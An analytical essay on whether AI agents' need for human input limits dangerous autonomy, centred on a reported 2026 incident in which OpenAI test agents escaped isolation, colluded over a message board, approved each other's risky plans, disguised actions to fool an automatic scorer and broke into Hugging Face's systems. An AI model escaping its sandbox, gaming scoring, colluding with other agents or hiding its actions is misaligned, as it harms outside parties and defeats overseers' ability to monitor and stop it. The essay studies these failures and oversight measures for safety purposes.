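Better organisation can remove much of the demand for human attention, contrary to what the fourth premise suggests. Agents can settle questions about how to do the work, reuse old answers and coordinate with each other, and they will probably get better at all three. The person still has to answer new questions about the goal and do whatever checking remains.

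The remaining need for human attention may be too small to limit agents. A manager who can support 250 tasks a day but has only 30 worth doing isn't short of attention, and would benefit more from better agents. Neither paper by Ide and Talamàs can settle whether people are usually in this position, because their models assume that human time is scarce. Both papers assume that computing power is abundant compared with human time, and the earlier one also assumes that there is always more work worth doing than people and agents can handle.

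The number of tasks worth doing may grow, though. One Useful Thing suggests that when organising becomes easier, organisations will attempt things they couldn't staff before. Someone has to decide what each new project is for, with no earlier decisions to reuse. The fourth premise is therefore weak for routine work such as a hundredth sales report, which an organisation of agents could produce with almost no help. It is strongest for a firm that keeps starting new kinds of work, because each new goal needs human attention however well the agents organise themselves.

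## Whether the need for human input restrains risky autonomy

If every new goal needs a person's attention, this will inconvenience organisations but may benefit everyone else, because an agent that has to keep returning to a person can't get far with something dangerous on its own. This hopeful argument also has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Dangerous undertakings are open-ended.
2. Open-ended undertakings need human input.
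3. A person who gives input notices trouble and can stop it.
4. The need for input will last.

Conclusion: the need for human input restrains risky autonomy.

Suppose the manager asks an agent to run the whole online shop for a year. The agent would have to ask about suppliers, refunds, discounts and staff. If it started doing something harmful, such as selling customers' data, the manager would have had hundreds of conversations in which to notice. The argument is attractive because the agent couldn't do the job without asking, so no new law or safety technique would be needed to make it ask.

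### An attack that nobody had to explain

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' conduct "dangerous actions that no human directed".

The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to obtain a secret piece of text by exploiting a known weakness in a program. Scoring is automatic. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions specified which weakness the agent had to use and included a claim that any other method would fail. The agents therefore had a precise goal and constraint, and no reason to ask anyone about preferences.

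However, many of the tasks were impossible, because the weakness couldn't give access to the secret. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other. Many stuck agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

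The first premise is therefore false as a general rule. A dangerous task can combine a narrow goal that a machine can score with an open route to it. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem had the same combination, with a much better result. Many harmful goals, such as more money in an account or control of a computer, are also easy to measure, so an agent can check its own progress towards them.

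The agents did lack some information that people had, but needing information restrains an agent only if it asks and waits for the answer. METR concludes that the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They had already found a way to produce the secret text, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Someone at OpenAI could have told them this in one sentence.

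The incident doesn't show how often ordinary agents would behave like this. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test. OpenAI later found that running the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But the agents in July kept a large, complicated project going for days without human help, which would be unexpected if the second premise were true.

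### Agents that asked each other

The agents did ask for help, but from other agents. The message board that most of them used began with a request for ideas, posted by an agent whose task was impossible. Questions and requests were very common on the first evening.

Agents also asked each other for permission. METR describes a system in which agents could announce a plan, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. This sometimes worked quite well, but one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when nobody did. OpenAI reports that another agent recognised that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to a real company's systems, and paused. A second agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

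This is a serious problem for the second premise, because even if an undertaking needs input, it may not have to come from a person. When the task is producing sales reports, a middle layer of agents that answers other agents' questions saves a manager's attention. But it also means that an agent with doubts may never raise them with anyone who has the authority to say no. OpenAI says its agents weren't discerning enough about whom they worked with, and it is training them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

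Some agents saw what was happening on the message board and refused to take part, and others argued against particular tactics. They held back because they judged the actions wrong or outside the task, not because they lacked information.

### Goals that need no clarification

Whether a requirement is missing depends on the goal, so an agent that misreads the goal may not notice that anything is missing. For example, an agent told to "reduce complaints" might delete them, which it could do without further instructions.

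An agent that pursues its own goal has even less reason to ask, because it needs to know the manager's preferences only to predict whether the manager would interfere. It may still need people to provide passwords, money or physical work, but it could get these through requests that sound harmless.

People can also use agents to do harm on purpose. The agent may well need input, but the person who gives it wants the harmful result and won't stop it. The need for input could still limit the scale of such harm, because a fraudster who has to explain each new scheme to the agents can run only so many at once. This limit is weakest for a scheme that works the same way every time, since the fraudster has to explain it only once.

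#### Risk and autonomy in ordinary use

If dangerous work needed human input, agents' riskiest actions should also be the ones people direct most. Anthropic offers a rough test. Claude rated almost a million agent actions from customers' own systems, scoring from 1 to 10 how much harm each action could cause and how independently the agent seemed to work. Anthropic then grouped similar actions. The table shows some of the groups with unusually high ratings.

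| Kind of action | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Showing patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking that computer systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Anthropic found few groups that rated high on both risk and autonomy, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. These findings give the hopeful argument some support. But the group with the highest risk rating in Anthropic's list also has one of the highest autonomy ratings. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest groups were tests rather than real attacks, though the Hugging Face incident also began as a test.

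The data also can't show why people were involved in the risky work. An agent that moves chemicals may depend on a person for instructions, or the laboratory may require a person's approval before the agent moves them. Both would produce the same low autonomy rating. A better agent would need fewer instructions, but the laboratory could still require approval.

### Answering a question without seeing the danger

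The third premise makes two claims, that a person who gives input notices trouble and that they can stop it.

An agent's question reveals something the agent doesn't know, but much less about what it is doing. Suppose the sales agent asks whether the day should end at midnight in New York or Los Angeles, and has meanwhile copied the whole customer table to an outside website to draw its charts. The manager can answer correctly without learning about the copy. To find out, the manager would have to ask their own question or look at the agent's actions.

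Requests for approval are more useful here, because they are about actions. But too many of them can weaken the restraint on the agent. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, one of the actions is dangerous, and the manager can examine only 20 requests properly. If the manager picks those 20 at random and approves the rest without reading them, the chance of examining the dangerous one is 10%. If the agent asked only about the 20 riskiest actions, the manager could examine them all, and would catch the dangerous one if it was among them.

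Mitchell and colleagues call the loss of attention "approval fatigue" and argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. They also point out that the user wants the agent to finish the task but is supposed to judge whether each step is safe. A manager who needs the sales report by noon has a reason to approve whatever will get it done. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that agents' work be approved by someone who doesn't benefit from it. That is good advice for a hospital or a bank, but the hopeful argument depends on the person who knows what the agent should do also checking whether its steps are safe, and that person is usually the one who wants the task done.

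They also describe how approvals from tired users could affect future agents. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals and ratings. If a tired user approves any plan that reads smoothly, training may reward smooth plans over careful ones, which would make the next agent harder to supervise. They present this as a possible failure, and so far it is only a possibility. Much of their evidence on human supervision comes from older kinds of automation, chatbots or people's descriptions of their own fatigue, so the size of the effect for agents is uncertain.

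People may adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise during a long plan. That distinction is fair, but it concerns the difficulty of judging each step, and people could also adapt by judging fewer steps. Many experienced Claude Code users already do this when they approve less and interrupt more. Anthropic likewise argues that people can oversee agents well without approving each step, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

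#### Warnings that didn't lead to a stop

Noticing that something is odd doesn't by itself put people in a position to intervene. In late May 2026, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI's security staff investigated and closed some of the gaps. But according to OpenAI, the leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. The tests resumed, and the agents soon found new ways to communicate. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

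So people noticed, and people had the power to stop the tests, but no one stopped them in time. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run or allow it to restart.

The agents' activity was also too extensive for anyone to read in full. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long records of agents' actions and reasoning. They had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents, which made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. The reading agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one described an act of deception without making clear that it was deceptive. In about 7% of the records, an agent had disguised some of what it was doing. The agents seem to have meant this to fool the automatic scorer, but it would also make the records harder for a person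 to check.

Automatic monitoring would probably have done better than a person waiting for questions. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the system wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI improved its monitoring and made this estimate with hindsight, so the system might do worse against a different kind of attack. For the most severe alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise should pause the activity. OpenAI ultimately wants shutdowns in severe cases to be automatic, which suggests it doesn't expect human attention to be fast enough.

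### Whether people will stay involved

The last premise is that agents will keep needing human input. As they learn to search records, reuse old answers and guess better, they will need less input for any given kind of task. Companies also have a reason to speed up this decline. In a 2024 paper quoted by Understanding AI, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and several co-authors warned that organisations might have to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions, or risk being outcompeted".

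Suppose two online shops let agents set their prices. One has a person approve every change and adjusts its prices once a day. The other adjusts them every minute with nobody watching. If the agents rarely make mistakes, the second shop will win customers from the first, which will have to drop the approvals or keep losing business. If the agents often make costly mistakes, such as selling televisions for $5, the first shop will do better.

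Competition therefore removes the person only when their contribution is worth less to the firm than the delay they cause. A firm has good reason to keep someone who prevents its own losses, but much less reason to keep someone who mainly prevents harm to outsiders, unless the law makes the firm pay for that harm. This weakens the hopeful argument, because the most worrying risks of autonomous agents fall mostly on people who aren't the agents' customers.

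In the Understanding AI article, Timothy B. Lee says he thinks Bengio and Hinton's warning shows "a failure of imagination". In his view, organisations can let agents do routine work under supervision while people make the strategic decisions. He expects some organisations to supervise their agents badly, but sees no slippery slope towards an AI takeover.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a broader version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect that as machines take over more tasks, a growing share of people's work will be controlling AI and specifying what it should do, and they argue that poorly controlled AI will often make too many mistakes to be worth using. If they are right, firms will tend to keep people involved, at least where they bear the cost of their own errors.

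#### Agents built for working together

People might also stay involved because the work is better when they do. In a 2026 essay, Unger and Narayanan argue that AI can develop in more than one direction, and that researchers devote too much effort to replacing human labour. They complain that a "human in the loop" is often involved only at the start and end of a task, and they want agents that a person can steer throughout.

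That would require a different kind of agent, one that shows its sources, assumptions and methods as it works, in a form its user can follow and change. It would also have to be fast, because a user can't have a conversation with an agent that takes 20 minutes to answer each question. Unger and Narayanan illustrate the first point by imagining that programmers had never shared their source code, so coding agents had learned to produce finished programs that nobody could read. Such agents would replace programmers more than help them. Unger and Narayanan suggest that agents in law, medicine and many sciences risk developing this way, because few public records show how people in those fields work.

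This proposal looks more promising for safety than waiting for an agent's questions. A manager who watches the sales report take shape might notice both the wrong time zone and the copied customer table. But the manager would have to give the agent continuous attention, which people hope to save by running several agents at once.

It isn't clear that enough firms will pay for collaborative agents. Unger and Narayanan say that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaboration after disappointing attempts at automation, but they admit that theirs is a minority position. The data that collaborative agents need could also be used to automate jobs. Companies are already racing to record how people do their work, often for that purpose.

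### Does AI research still wait for people?

AI research is an important test of the hopeful argument because agents that improve AI could make every other kind of agent more capable. It seems to be the kind of open-ended work where human input should matter most. The evidence from OpenAI and METR fits this so far, since people still set the priorities and agents do worst on the longer and more open-ended research tasks.

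Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much the need for human input slows research. The table shows how many times faster a research project gets if people must still do some share of the original work, such as choosing what to study and judging the results. The shares and speeds are invented.

| Share that people must do | Agents 20 times as fast as people | Agents 100 times as fast | Highest possible |
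|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 5% | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 17 | 50 | 100 |

If people must do a quarter of the work, even infinitely fast agents can't make research more than four times as fast. If people must do only 5%, the limit rises to twenty times, so the need for human input restrains the pace much less.

The table also shows why the restraint may not last. The more human input slows research, the more a laboratory gains by reducing it. A laboratory in the first row, with agents 20 times as fast as people, gains very little by making them five times faster still. Reducing the human share from 25% to 5% would make its research almost three times as fast.

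Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, which suggests that the human share is shrinking. Claude did this work under human supervision, and leading a project is different from deciding that it is worth doing. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Even so, a rise that large in six months makes it hard to assume that AI research will keep needing people as much as it does now.

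Some of the work needs little human direction. Agents can measure their own progress toward a goal such as "make this model train faster without making it worse", and a person who sets one such goal can keep many agents busy for weeks. Computing power may then limit the work more than human attention does, because the agents have to run experiments to find out what helps.

People can also set priorities without supervising agents. In the laboratory where the Hugging Face attack happened, people chose to measure their models' hacking skills, selected the test and decided to resume it after the outage. None of these decisions required them to look at what individual agents were doing.

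### Needing people and deciding to keep them

An agent may stop to involve a person because it lacks information, or because somebody has decided that it must, whether or not it could continue. These are very different reasons, and the hopeful argument conflates them.

| | The agent needs information | People require a decision |
|---|---|---|
| In the sales report | Which time zone defines a day | Whether the sales team may see customers' names |
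| When the agent stops | When it notices a gap | Before a certain kind of action |
| Effect of a more capable agent | It asks less often | It still has to stop, unless it gets around the rule |
| Who gains by removing the stop | Nearly everyone | Whoever wants the result sooner |

The first limits how useful the agent is. People work to remove it by keeping better records, buying better models and storing old answers, and they are usually right to. The second is a deliberate check, which people keep even though it slows them down.

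OpenAI's response to the attack is an example of a deliberate check. In August 2026, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and some staff moved to security and safety work. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI says this caused "significant cost and delays" to its research. The company stopped because it wasn't confident that continuing was safe, not because the models needed information from a person before training could continue.

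Such a check can be triggered by danger, whereas an agent asks questions only when it is uncertain. The check can also stay in place as agents improve, and even become stricter because they have improved. OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in this kind of training or in tests.

Deliberate checks also have weaknesses. OpenAI introduced these only after the attack, and whoever imposes a pause can also end it. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August, two days after publishing its account of the incident. That may have been the right decision, but outsiders had no say in it. A laboratory that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up, so the argument about competition applies to pauses too. Rules that bind every laboratory would reduce this pressure.

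#### Training agents to stop

Developers can also make asking for input a deliberate check. After the attack, OpenAI expanded the training that rewards its models for recognising a broken task and asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent with this training would have had a better option in July than searching endlessly for a way to cheat. The habit could persist even if the agent became capable enough to find a dubious way forward, because it would be rewarded for not taking it.

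The habit of stopping would also be useful in ordinary work. If a manager asks for a report on a month with no orders in the database, an agent that says so is far more helpful than one that invents figures or searches a colleague's private files. Companies have a commercial reason to train agents to stop in such cases. Cases where continuing would please the user but harm someone else are a harder test of the habit.

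Stopping to ask for help doesn't achieve much if nobody is available to answer. An agent that stops on an impossible task at midnight may wait until morning, and a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once can't have a person examine every stop. A safe stop therefore has to be a good enough outcome by itself. It is in a test of hacking skills, because an unsolved task does no harm. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's data to a new system may do more damage than one that finishes.

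### Which risks the need for input reduces

The need for human input protects best when an agent is trying to do what its user wants and knows it doesn't know enough. On new work, such an agent will probably ask before it goes far in the wrong direction. This protection should last as long as people keep starting new things and care how they turn out, but it covers less of the work as each kind of task becomes familiar, and it has already almost disappeared for something like a hundredth sales report.

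The need for human input also puts some limit on how much one person can do with many agents, for good or ill. Someone who wanted to use agents to take over a company or a government would face many unfamiliar decisions, and would have to make them personally or trust an agent to make them. This limit will probably weaken as agents get better at predicting what their users would decide. Agents also remove an older restraint, the need for cooperation from human helpers, some of whom may refuse.

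The need for human input does little to restrain agents that have a measurable goal, misunderstand their instructions or follow aims of their own. Such agents can keep going without asking, and the one large attack by autonomous agents described here was one of these cases. Making agents more capable won't add protection, because they will have fewer reasons to consult anyone. Limits on what agents can access, monitoring that runs whether or not they ask, and people with the authority to stop them would address these risks more directly.

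People still slow AI research by choosing its direction, but this restraint can't be relied on for long. If the share of work led by agents keeps growing at close to its 2026 pace, the restraint may last a few years or less. After that, a laboratory that wants people to control the pace will have to require it, even though its agents could work faster without them.
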